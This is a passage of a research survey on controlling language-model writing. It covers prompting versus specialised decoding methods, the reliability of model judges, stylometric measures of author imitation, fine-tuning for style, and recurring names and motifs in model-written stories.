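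Code checked the requests about structure. With one set of openings, the model wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time but exactly five words only 12% of the time. It never produced text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. The model dates from 2023, and current models count far better.

### Prompting compared with specialised methods

Before chatbots became common, researchers controlled content mainly by retraining a model or adjusting its token probabilities as it wrote. FUDGE, for example, trains a classifier on unfinished texts and uses it to raise the probability of tokens likely to lead to the requested quality. DExperts uses two small models, one trained on texts with the quality and one on texts without it, and raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the first model than under the second.

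Ashok and Póczos expected such methods to help models that already follow instructions, and were surprised to find that a plain prompt usually worked better. On the world news task, the prompt scored 7.89, FUDGE 7.14 and DExperts 7.20. The prompt also produced more fluent text, scoring 7.72 compared with 7.27 for FUDGE and 6.40 for DExperts.

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran twelve systems with the same four sets of openings and three random seeds. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the results of three classifiers. Two of the systems were ordinary language models controlled by a prompt.

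| System | Sentiment | Topic | All four keywords | Sentiment and topic together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialised system | 92.6% | 84.3% | 100% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 70B with a prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B with a prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | – | 12.5% |

Prior CTG, a modified version of the much smaller GPT-2, had the best specialised score in every column except keywords, where C BART was best. But the specialised systems varied widely, so Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that they consistently outperform general-purpose models is too broad. DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment, no better than chance, although its developers had reported 95.4% on one of the same sets of openings. Multi CTG was also at chance for sentiment and topic together.

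The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The earlier comparison did not include Prior CTG or GeDi, the systems that beat prompting on topic control by the widest margin. Prompting beat DExperts in both comparisons.

All three topic classifiers had learned their four categories from AG News, a collection of news articles. This also favoured specialised systems trained on similar labels, because they learn what counts as "World" in that collection, whereas a prompted model is given only the word. The prompted models did worst on "World" and "Business", the two vaguest labels. The same Llama 2 texts also scored 59.9% for topic with one classifier and 47.6% with another, so some of the model's shortfall is probably due to disagreement about the labels.

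Both prompted models date from 2023, so the comparison does not show how well a current model would do. The keyword result is certainly out of date, because the best model in Jaroslawicz and colleagues' test included 68% of 500 required words.

When Llama 2 had to produce a given sentiment and a given topic together, it got the sentiment right in 87.6% of texts and the topic right in 55.7%. It got both right in 48.4%, close to the 48.8% expected if the two failed independently (0.876 × 0.557). Failures therefore seem to compound for content much as they do for Vasileva's program-checked rules, although this test covered only one old model and two requirements.

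### From a topic to a theme

A text can be on a topic without developing a theme. Suppose a clerk mentions an old loan on the first page and spends the rest of the story looking for a lost cat. The story mentions debt, but nothing in the plot depends on it. A theme is developed when the characters' choices, the events and the ending would be different without it. Topic classifiers only test whether a topic is present, and the studies that come closest to testing development do so indirectly.

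In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a one-sentence thematic premise. GPT-4o then wrote a new story of the same length from each premise without seeing the original.

One original story follows a man drinking on a park bench and flashes back to him drunk in a playground, shouting for a missing child. The premise became a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair" over a loss caused by negligence and addiction. GPT-4o's version is about Sam, who was drunk on the couch when a car killed his five-year-old daughter. He sits in the dark with a bottle of whiskey and her stuffed lion. In the last lines he feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honour her memory by changing.

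The new story includes every part of the premise, and the guilt drives the whole plot. But the model added a hint of recovery, which the premise does not mention. If the prompt had included the rule "no character finds redemption", this ending would have been a borderline case.

Klinge and colleagues did not score how well the stories kept to their premises. They asked 101 people which story in each pair was more kitschy and which they enjoyed more, without saying who wrote them. Participants first chose one of four definitions of kitsch:

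| Definition of kitsch | Judgements that the model's story was kitschier |
|---|---|
| Sentimental, with stock emotions | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 70.6% |
| Ironic, quirky or to a special taste | 42.2% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 31.8% |

The first two definitions match academic accounts of kitsch. The philosopher Tomas Kulka adds the criterion that kitsch does not enrich what people already associate with its subject. This is close to having a theme without developing it, but none of the four definitions covers it directly. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o's treatment of a theme tends to be sentimental and easy to follow, but gives only indirect evidence that it is shallow.

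The premises may also have encouraged sentimentality. GPT-4o wrote them, using words such as "heartbreaking" and "tragic" that invite an emotional story. The human authors had no such premises. A fairer test would give a neutrally worded premise to both the model and a group of writers.

How much readers enjoy a story is a poor measure of how well it develops its theme. Participants preferred the model's story in 67% of comparisons, whichever definition of kitsch they had chosen. Those who defined kitsch as easy reading had an 80% chance of enjoying the model's story more when they found it the kitschier of the two, and a 52% chance when they did not.

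*Style over Story* (2025) looked at which features of a story models treat as important. Jung, Choi and colleagues wrote 200 possible constraints, 50 each for style, events, characters and setting. In the main condition, six commercial models each chose 20 from a shuffled, unlabelled list and explained their choices. The whole study had 8,820 runs.

Models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints about equally often. Out of 20 choices, that is roughly seven on style, five on setting, four on events and four on characters, compared with five of each in an even split. The title is a little strong, because about 13 of the 20 choices still concern the story. When instructions asked for creativity, models chose fewer event and character constraints and more setting constraints, but chose style constraints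 just as often.

Ease of execution does not explain why models prefer style constraints. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for either the constraints that would make the best story or those that would be easiest to execute, and it chose 11% fewer style constraints when asked for the easiest. Models also chose positive turning points about twice as often as expected, which could work against a rule that forbids redemption.

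But none of the models wrote a story. A model that seldom chooses event constraints might still follow one when the prompt requires it. Jung and colleagues leave the link between choosing constraints and writing stories to later work. Their results are more relevant to features the prompt leaves unspecified than to rules it states.

No published experiment appears to give a model several thematic rules at once, have readers check each rule in the finished stories, and compare the results with stories written without the rules. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) describes one of the closest experiments. Its story prompts combine constraints drawn at random from a set of 50, such as including a curious child and describing a small village. However, it scores the stories by perplexity, a measure of how well another model predicts the text. This does not show whether a story includes the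 child, because a low perplexity could mean that the story fits its constraints or only that its wording is conventional.

### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges can be far too lenient. When Harada and colleagues ran a test with ten rules and GPT-4o as the judge, the judge's score was 0.657 and the program's was 0.213. With five rules, GPT-4o found that 81.5% of texts kept them all, but the true figure was 57.4%.

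Going from five rules to ten widened the gap from 24 points to 44, but the judge did not necessarily become more lenient. Let p be the true share of texts that keep every rule and J the share that the judge passes. If the judge passes every text that deserves it, the share of bad texts it also passes is:

f = (J − p) / (1 − p)

By this calculation, the judge seems to have passed 57% of the faulty texts with five rules and 56% with ten. Its score became less accurate with ten rules because more texts were faulty. The judge's leniency therefore distorts scores most on the prompts that are hardest for models.

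These rules concerned features such as length, punctuation and letter case, where a language model can easily miscount. A judge may do better at deciding whether a character has paid a debt. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) offer evidence closer to fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They gave people three stories at a time and asked which of two had a narrative closer to the third. In 100 such comparisons, pairs of annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time, and a GPT-5 judge agreed with the annotators 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

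The judge was nearly as good as a second person, though far from perfect. It erred most often where people also disagreed. When three different models had written the three stories, the annotators agreed on 76% of comparisons and the judge matched them on 68%. Where its reported confidence was highest, it matched them on 92.8%. A researcher could therefore accept the highest-confidence verdicts and have people read the rest.

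Judges can also reach different verdicts on a rule depending on which other rules they see. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge assessed the whole set of rules in one call and then each rule in a separate call. A conversation that breaks any rule also breaks the set, so the two procedures should agree.

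Verdicts were inconsistent in 10–30% of conversations with two rules and in 40–80% with the full set of 57. In one conversation, an AI assistant told a parent to try giving melatonin to a ten-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

Some of that rise may come from false alarms accumulating across checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, 57 independent checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of faultless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The comparison of individual rules is more convincing. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and almost all of these verdicts were more lenient when the judge saw the full set. Without an answer key, though, the stricter verdicts are not necessarily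 correct.

Liao and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the inconsistency. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three judges and increased it in two. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own single-rule verdicts cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. The training changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. They also rewrote the rules to add exemptions and a clear order of priority. The two best rewritten sets made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and 4% newly inconsistent.

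A consistent judge can still be wrong, and none of these tests involved stories. For a short list such as the debt signature, the simplest precaution is to ask the judge about one rule per call and combine the answers with code. If each call has the same 2% false alarm rate, five calls would wrongly fail about 10% of good stories, so people should read the stories that fail as well as a sample of those that pass.

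### A test for the debt signature

A small experiment could measure what the debt signature adds. One model would write 100 stories of about 1,000 words in each of four conditions. The first prompt is only a request for a story. The second adds the five rules, the third adds a request for the style of Ernest Hemingway, and the fourth adds both. Everything else stays the same.

Someone who will not judge the 400 stories then removes the prompts and shuffles them. Two coders decide independently whether each story follows each rule. They use definitions written in advance, for example that water damage "recurs" if it appears in at least two scenes. A coder who notices both a flooded office and an unpaid debt will soon guess the prompt, so it helps to give each coder only one rule to check.

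All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Stories out of 100 that keep the rule | Neither | Signature only | Style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt nobody can repay | 2 | 96 | 3 | 94 |
| Recurring water damage | 4 | 95 | 6 | 93 |
| Workplace setting | 30 | 99 | 22 | 98 |
| No redemption | 45 | 78 | 70 | 84 |
| Debt still stands at the end | 1 | 90 | 2 | 91 |
| All five rules | 0 | 67 | 0 | 69 |

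The first column gives the base rates. Lift is the rate with the signature minus the base rate, in percentage points. Water damage has a lift of 91 points (95 − 4), so the rule accounts for nearly all its appearances. The redemption rule has a lift of only 33 points (78 − 45), because 45 in every 100 stories had no redemption even without the signature. Of the other 55, which would have broken the rule, the signature corrected 33, or 60%.

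A result of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 89% to 98%, using a standard 95% interval. With 19 out of 20, the range would be 76% to 99%. The 33-point lift for the redemption rule is the difference between two uncertain rates, and its interval is about 20 to 46 points.

The style columns show whether an author's name also changes the content. In this example, Hemingway's name alone raises the share of stories without redemption from 45% to 70%. Adding the signature raises the share by 33 points without the style request, but by only 14 with it. The 19-point difference has an interval of about 2 to 36, so 100 stories per condition are barely enough to detect that the two instructions overlap. Testing whether the style request produced anything like Hemingway's prose requires separate measures of authorial style.

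The last rule needs another comparison. Stories written without the signature seldom contain a debt, so few can end with one outstanding. The apparent lift of 89 points therefore mostly shows that the signature put a debt into the story. A fifth group of stories could use only the first three rules. If the debt were still outstanding at the end of 40% of those stories, the two outcome rules would have a combined lift of 50 points.

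A lenient judge would overstate compliance and understate the lift. Suppose a model judge replaced the coders and passed every story without redemption, but also 40% of the stories with it. The pass rate with the signature would rise from 78% to 87%, and the base rate would rise from 45% to 67%, so the measured lift would shrink from 33 points to 20.

To test whether a story develops each motif and subject, the coders could also ask whether any event would have to change if an editor removed it. If 95 stories mentioned water damage in at least two scenes, but it affected the plot in only 60, for example by ruining a ledger or closing an office, the rule would control the motif's presence much better than its use.

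One signature is also a narrow test. Ten signatures with ten stories each would use the same number of stories per condition and show whether the result depends on debt and damp. But stories from the same signature would tend to succeed or fail together, so the overall rate would be less certain than the usual interval for 100 independent stories suggests.

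## Authorship studies: how style imitation differs from rules about content

To test whether a model can write like a particular person, researchers use measures from stylometry. Many of these measures rely on function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "which". Writers need these words whatever their subject and seldom choose them consciously, so the frequencies of these words tend to differ more between authors than between texts by the same author.

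### How researchers measure style

One standard method, Cosine Delta, takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word w, it expresses the frequency f in a given text as a number of standard deviations from the collection's average:

z_w = (f_w − μ_w) / σ_w

Each text becomes a list of these numbers. The distance between texts A and B depends on the angle between their lists:

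d(A, B) = 1 − (z_A · z_B) / (|z_A| |z_B|)

The distance is 0 when both texts overuse and underuse the same words in the same proportions. The 50 most frequent words are almost all function words. The 1,000 most frequent also include words about the subject, such as "fish" and "boat" in a novel set at sea.

Researchers also count sentence lengths, punctuation, parts of speech and types of clause. They can combine such counts into a profile of an author, with an average μ for each feature and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The distance of a new text x from the profile is then:

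d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

This is the Mahalanobis distance. It works like a count of standard deviations, except that two features that usually rise together don't count twice.

Attribution models pick the most likely author of a text from a list, and verification models estimate whether two texts have the same author. Both are now usually neural networks trained on texts by known authors. They tend to be more accurate than methods based on counts of hand-picked features, but ordinary training doesn't make them ignore a text's subject. Detectors of machine text estimate only whether a person or a model wrote something, so they can measure how far a model has moved from its usual style but not how close it is to a given author's.

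### Four hundred everyday authors

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used all of these approaches except Cosine Delta. They took news articles, emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 people, and GPT-4.1 summarised each text in the test set. Six models then each wrote a new version of the text from its summary and five other texts by the same author. Each model produced more than 40,000 texts, about 63% of them blog posts. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summaries alone.

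| Measure | News | Email | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified as the same author, five samples | 95–97% | 96–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |
| Verified as the same author, no samples | 93–94% | 85–86% | 49–57% | 8–10% |
| Author among the top five guesses, five samples | 92% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| Author among the top five guesses, no samples | 88% | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| Passed as human, five samples | 20% | 54% | 21% | 19% |

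The verification rows show the range across models, and the other rows are for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On texts by the real authors, the verification models were right 88% to 91% of the time, and the detector, GPTZero, classified at least 99% as human. It classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's non-email imitations as human, though Wang and colleagues suspect that it is especially good at detecting text from GPT models.

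Samples helped in every genre, but scores hardly changed between two samples and ten. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text cut attribution accuracy from 69% to 36% for email and from 44% to 22% for blogs, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of the author's range.

The models followed the summaries about equally well with and without samples. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, they scored 0.75 to 0.78 with samples and 0.74 to 0.76 without. This measure is too coarse to catch a changed ending, but the scores show that the models took the general content from the summaries and didn't need samples for it.

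The measures in this experiment give conflicting results about which genre models imitate better, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. On a subset of the texts, the verification models accepted 96% of the news imitations and only 19% of the blog imitations, which is consistent with the usual conclusion that models imitate formal writing well and informal writing badly. Profiles built from explicit style features suggest the opposite. On the same subset, imitated blog posts were closer to the right author's profile than to other authors' profiles 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the authors' own posts. For news, the figure was 60% for imitations and 69% for the authors' own articles.

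### Subject matter as a false sign of style

One explanation is that attribution and verification depend heavily on subject matter. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, give a formal account of the problem. An author a has a content distribution C_a, which describes what the author tends to write about, and an expression distribution S_a(t | c), which describes how the author would put content c into words. Readers see only texts t in which the two are mixed:

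T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

In these terms, a thematic signature restricts c and leaves S open. Style imitation should reproduce S_a for whatever content the user supplies.

If a reader can tell the content from the text, and authors a and b are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a wrote it are:

P(a | t) / P(b | t) = [ C_a(c) / C_b(c) ] × [ S_a(t | c) / S_b(t | c) ]

Suppose journalist A writes about oil fifty times as often as journalist B, and a language model produces an article about oil in phrasing that is ten times more likely to come from B. The odds that A wrote it are still 50 × 1/10, or five to one. An attribution model would therefore classify the article as A's, and a researcher might report a successful imitation of A's style.

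When models wrote news without samples, the right journalist was still among the top five guesses in 84% to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. The models were given only a GPT-4.1 summary of the journalist's text, which could preserve a few of the original phrases but little of the style. Wang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to content, since journalists cover distinct subjects. Adding five samples raised Gemini's score by only 4.5 points for news but by 31 points for email. The email gain is better evidence of imitation, although samples can also supply names, sign-offs and recurring subjects.

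Another problem with verification is that the experiment compared each imitation with the text its summary was based on, so the two always shared people and events. A verifier that treats shared content as a sign of shared authorship would pass many such pairs whatever their style. The blog pairs also shared content but scored low, which suggests that the blog verifier relied more on style, or at least on something the summaries left out.

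Researchers disagree about how well the same news collection controls for topic. Wang, Lau and colleagues describe it as controlled, because its journalists often cover the same corporate events. But the high attribution rate without samples suggests that many differences in subject remain. So do the results of two existing methods that try to measure style alone, which identified the right journalist out of fifty in only 4% and 8% of cases. The collection also contains real differences in style. When Wang, Lau and colleagues suppressed part of the content information in a fine-tuned model, its accuracy rose from 67% to 80%, so subject matter can hide stylistic evidence as well as be mistaken for it.

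### Describing a style in words

If five samples don't convey a style well, a writer could try describing it instead. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tried this with California parole hearings in *Exploring the Limits of Prompting LLMs with Speaker-Specific Rhetorical Fingerprints*. They measured ten features, including sentence complexity, legal jargon and the use of "I" and "we", in 25 decisions by each of four commissioners. They scored each feature relative to the average of the four. In the prompt, they put the scores into words, describing usage as "strong" if it was more than one standard deviation above average and "avoided" if it was at least one standard deviation below.

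GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 then read the transcript of a hearing and wrote the commissioner's decision. In a second version, the prompt contained no description and told the model to mirror the way the commissioner spoke in the transcript. The table shows two features for GPT-4.1, in standard deviations from the commissioners' average:

| Feature and source | Comm. 1 | Comm. 2 | Comm. 3 | Comm. 4 |
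|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I": the commissioner | 0.48 | −0.35 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| "I": model mirroring the transcript | −0.85 | −1.01 | −0.61 | −0.94 |
| "I": model given the description | −0.43 | −1.50 | 1.66 | −1.90 |
| Nominalisations: the commissioner | −0.01 | −0.35 | −1.00 | 1.36 |
| Nominalisations: model mirroring the transcript | 3.28 | 3.37 | 4.03 | 3.43 |
| Nominalisations: model given the description | 4.30 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 5.75 |

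Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "rehabilitation". GPT-4.1 used far more of them than any commissioner did, and describing commissioner 3, who used the fewest, did not help. Vocabulary was also much too varied in every condition, and for GPT-4.1 the description made this worse, raising the score from about 6 to about 16. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz conclude that each model has its own linguistic fingerprint that prompting cannot remove.

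That claim is too strong for the use of "I". Without a description, GPT-4.1 wrote much the same for all four commissioners. With a description, both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o put the commissioners in the right order for their use of "I". Asking GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek not to address the prisoner as "you" also worked. A model can choose a pronoun at a few recognisable points, whereas the rate of abstract nouns depends on small choices in nearly every sentence.

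The huge scores also need some caution, because the standard deviation is the spread between the averages of just four people doing the same job, so a modest difference from all of them can produce a huge score. The model was also not shown the colleagues' decisions, so it had no basis for judging what "frequent" meant compared with them. Cheng et al.'s formality scores had the same problem.

Naming an author has a similarly uneven effect. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote short novels on nine themes common to Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, such as isolation and the consequences of ambition. It wrote five texts on each theme, 45 in total: one in its default style, one in the style of each author, and one for each novel after being given a 15,000-word excerpt from it.

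GPT-4o wrote shorter sentences when imitating Hemingway and longer ones when imitating Shelley. Its default sentences averaged 15.0 words, and its Hemingway imitations averaged 13.5 when the prompt named him, near the novel's 14.2. The Shelley imitations averaged 17.7 words with her name and 19.8 with the excerpt, still far below the 41.5 in *Frankenstein*. GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied for Hemingway. Distinct words made up 34.6% of a typical 1,000-word stretch of his novel and 44.0% of GPT-4o's default writing. Adding his name raised the figure to 47.8%, and the excerpt lowered it only to 42.7%. GPT-4o seems to have imitated Hemingway's well-known short sentences but not his habit of repeating plain words.

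Cosine Delta, using the 1,000 most frequent words, separated all the imitations from the novels. Subject matter doesn't explain the differences among GPT-4o's sets of stories, because the themes stayed fixed. The comparison with the novels is weaker because there is only one book per author, and many of the 1,000 words come from that book's characters and setting.

### When descriptions work better

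Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, found that the right description of a style can work better than asking a model to imitate a sample. They collected 1,010 style features, such as "Use antithesis for effect", and had three models answer real questions while following random combinations of one to ten features, which produced 1.8 million answers. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its style, and trained a decoder to recover the style instructions from those numbers.

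The decoder can then describe a text it has never seen. One of its descriptions mentions a "poetic descriptive style" and anaphora, the repetition of opening words. An 8-billion-parameter model followed these descriptions while answering a different question. The researchers measured how much the style of its answer differed from that of the original text. They compared this distance with the results of baselines, most of which showed the model the text and asked for an imitation. The descriptions reduced the distance by 12.9% when a model had written the original and by 26.1% when a person had.

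This is good evidence that words can convey more of a style than a model picks up from a sample when casually asked to imitate it. The gains are relative, so they don't show that the imitations were close. Kim and Jurgens also scored the results mainly with the same style representation that the decoder takes as input, although two other representations gave the same ranking. All the texts were answers to online questions, which are very different from fiction.

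The hard part is finding the right description. When the 8-billion-parameter model described the texts itself, its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than randomly drawn instructions did. Format may explain some of that gap, since the random instructions were phrased like the correct ones. But a writer who asks a small model to describe a favourite author's writing and pastes the answer into a prompt may still get poor rules. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with images, where people failed to find a caption that worked even though one existed.

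A prompt can also specify style with exact numbers. In *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features*, Olar measured ten features of CNN articles, from word count to reading level, and put the average, minimum and maximum of each into a prompt. Five models had to reword an extract from Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, ten times with these numbers as targets and ten times without them.

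All five models came closer to the target word count. Converted to a typical error per text, the improvement ranged from about 40 words for GPT-4o to about 324 for Command R+. Reading level improved by about half a school grade for three models, but got worse by about half a grade for GPT-4o and 1.3 grades for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Counts of unique verbs and adjectives also improved, but longer texts contain more of both anyway, so much of the apparent success may come from matching the target length more closely.

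The numerical instructions mostly made the results worse when the task was to rewrite a sonnet by Oscar Wilde to match the statistics of a Yelp review. The experiment used only one outside text for each collection, so it cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the oddity of the task. The results support specifying a length but give little reason to specify an index of lexical variety.

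### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on an author's books lets a model learn habits that nobody has described. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares fine-tuning with prompting, with 28 trained writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes, as the human competitors. The writers produced 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words, imitating 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same instructions, which contained twenty excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style by literature students, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new excerpt.

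For the fine-tuned version, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. They left the passage that the model would later have to emulate out of the training data. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

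Judges then compared a human and a machine excerpt on the same content without knowing which was which. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the other 131 readers came from an online panel. The table shows how often the majority preferred the model's excerpt:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 17.3% | 62.2% |
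| Experts, closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Other readers, better writing | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Other readers, closer to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

This is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning conveys something about style that the prompts did not. Both excerpts in a pair had the same content, so judges could not favour one for being about the author's favourite subject. The prompts also gave more help than usual, with both examples and an expert description. Experts agreed moderately well with one another about style, while the other readers hardly agreed at all. One of those other readers complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though long sentences are typical of Wallace.

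The comparison between the two columns is imperfect. Fine-tuning covered 30 authors and one model, while prompting covered 50 authors and three models, and all of the models date from 2024. Fine-tuning also used far more of each author's writing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of having more text. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, results were flat between two and ten samples, which suggests that a few more excerpts would not have closed the gap, but nobody in either study put an author's complete works into a prompt.

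Fine-tuning also did better on much shorter texts. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing titles for researchers' papers, scored by word overlap with the real titles. Qwen3-8B scored 0.372 with five examples in the prompt and 0.461 after fine-tuning on the individual author. The paper's own method reached 0.440 without changing the model's weights. It calculates how the model's predictions differ from the author's actual next words, then uses those differences to adjust the predictions as the model writes. Word overlap in a title reflects the subject at least as much as the style, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model imitates an author's voice.

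Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, found that telling a 1.1-billion-parameter model to write like Cervantes in *Don Quixote* brought its text much closer to the novel's word sequences. The text's perplexity, as scored by a simple model of the book, fell by 76.7%. Light fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 93.3%, but that test used news headlines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A clumsy story would also score better on this measure if it mentioned knights and squires.

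### Separating style from content in the weights

A model that learns from an author's books also learns the author's subjects, which can make it worse at following a content rule. Wang, Lau and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with EDITORS, a method that fine-tunes a model while blocking part of the information about content.

The method begins by having a language model rewrite each training passage as plain statements that keep the people and events but lose the style. A small add-on to the main model, called an adapter, is trained on these statements, so it should mostly learn content. The researchers factor the adapter's weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

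ΔW = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the model's internal activations, and the first k of them, V_k, are those to which the content adapter responds most strongly. The researchers then discard this adapter and train a new one on the author's original passages. At selected points in the model, they replace the activations x with:

x′ = (I − V_k V_kᵀ) x

This removes the part of x that lies along the k content directions. The new adapter has to learn the author's habits from what remains. The same projection stays in place when the model writes.

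The test of the method covered thirty literary authors. Each model received an author to imitate and a short content request, such as a story about a stranded group working together to survive. Attribution models measured style, language models judged whether the text kept to the request, and a score for overlapping phrases measured copying from the author's books.

| System | Style score | Content score | Overlap with the author's books |
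|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Prompted GPT-4 followed the requested content almost perfectly, but its text was seldom recognisable as the target author's, although chance attribution would be only about 3%. Ordinary fine-tuning matched the author's style better and the content less well, and it copied heavily. EDITORS improved on ordinary fine-tuning on every measure but still followed the requested content much less reliably than prompted GPT-4 did. That loss of reliability would be a serious drawback for a writer with five rules about a debt, even if the voice improved.

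GPT-4's style score was 23.9 when the request named only an author and 10.8 when it also specified the content. The first score varied a lot, but we would expect this drop if some of the apparent style came from choosing the author's usual subjects. EDITORS scored almost the same in both settings, at 56.5 and 55.1.

Removing more content directions also helped. Raising the number removed, k, from 4 to 16 increased the content score from 54.7 to 69.5, while the style score changed little. This suggests that a model can represent some of an author's style separately from the author's subjects. But the evidence is only partly independent, because four of the six attribution models that scored the style came from the EDITORS method.

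### What can be stated and what has to be shown

Summarizing a text plainly is a rough way to separate its content from its style. A rule can usually state any feature that remains in the summary. A summary keeps the fact that the clerk still owes the money, but it loses the rhythm of the sentences in which he fails to pay. Both Wang and colleagues and Wang, Lau and colleagues use this test in their experiments when they reduce texts to summaries or neutral statements.

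A prompt can also state many features of style, such as sentence length, the narrator's use of "I", or a ban on semicolons. Habits that consist of hundreds of small choices are harder to state. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that no prompt can specify features like Marilynne Robinson's long chains of dependent clauses and her movement between concrete images and reflection. Their own description does specify these features, but it leaves out when to use each one and how often. A list of Robinson's 1,000 most common words with their frequencies would be exact and readable, but no writer could use it sentence by sentence, and there is no evidence that a model could either. Examples convey part of this information, and training on whole books conveys more.

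Examples don't replace rules about content, though. Five emails show how somebody writes, but not what the next one should contain. Even when examples and rules can both convey a feature, rules may work better, as they did when Bohr wanted shorter code.

Some features can be classed as either style or content. The content descriptions in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment included whether the narrator wrote in the first or third person, while Siskou and Hautli-Janisz treated the choice between "I" and "we" as style. The literature students' account of Ottessa Moshfegh's style describes her characters as "amoral, frank, bleakly funny, very smart, and perverse in their motivations". This describes the people in her stories, so a model that follows it is also following rules about content. The four-condition test for the debt signature would detect this kind of overlap.

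Style can also affect whether a story follows a thematic rule. Suppose the clerk in the debt story returns a ledger to his employer and walks home. The story comes close to redeeming him if the narrator reports his relief, but leaves the question open if the narrator describes only the ledger and the walk. The tighter version of the redemption rule, which forbids amends and forgiveness, suits a reticent style better because it doesn't depend on how much the narrator reveals.

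## Large samples of stories: what models write where the rules are silent

A story that follows all five rules of the debt signature still needs a name for the clerk, a town, a narrator and hundreds of other details, which the prompt leaves to the model. A single story can't reveal the model's habits, so researchers collect large numbers of stories from the same prompts and look for recurring choices.

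### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story using five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model each answered every prompt 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last is "lighthouse". "Lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

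Hamilton and Mimno chose these words because they were so common in the stories, so a high total was to be expected. The comparison with other writing is better evidence. The table gives occurrences per million words:

| Word | Model stories | Published novels | Fiction on the web | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
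| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the model stories as in 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021, while "mayor" is only seven times as common.

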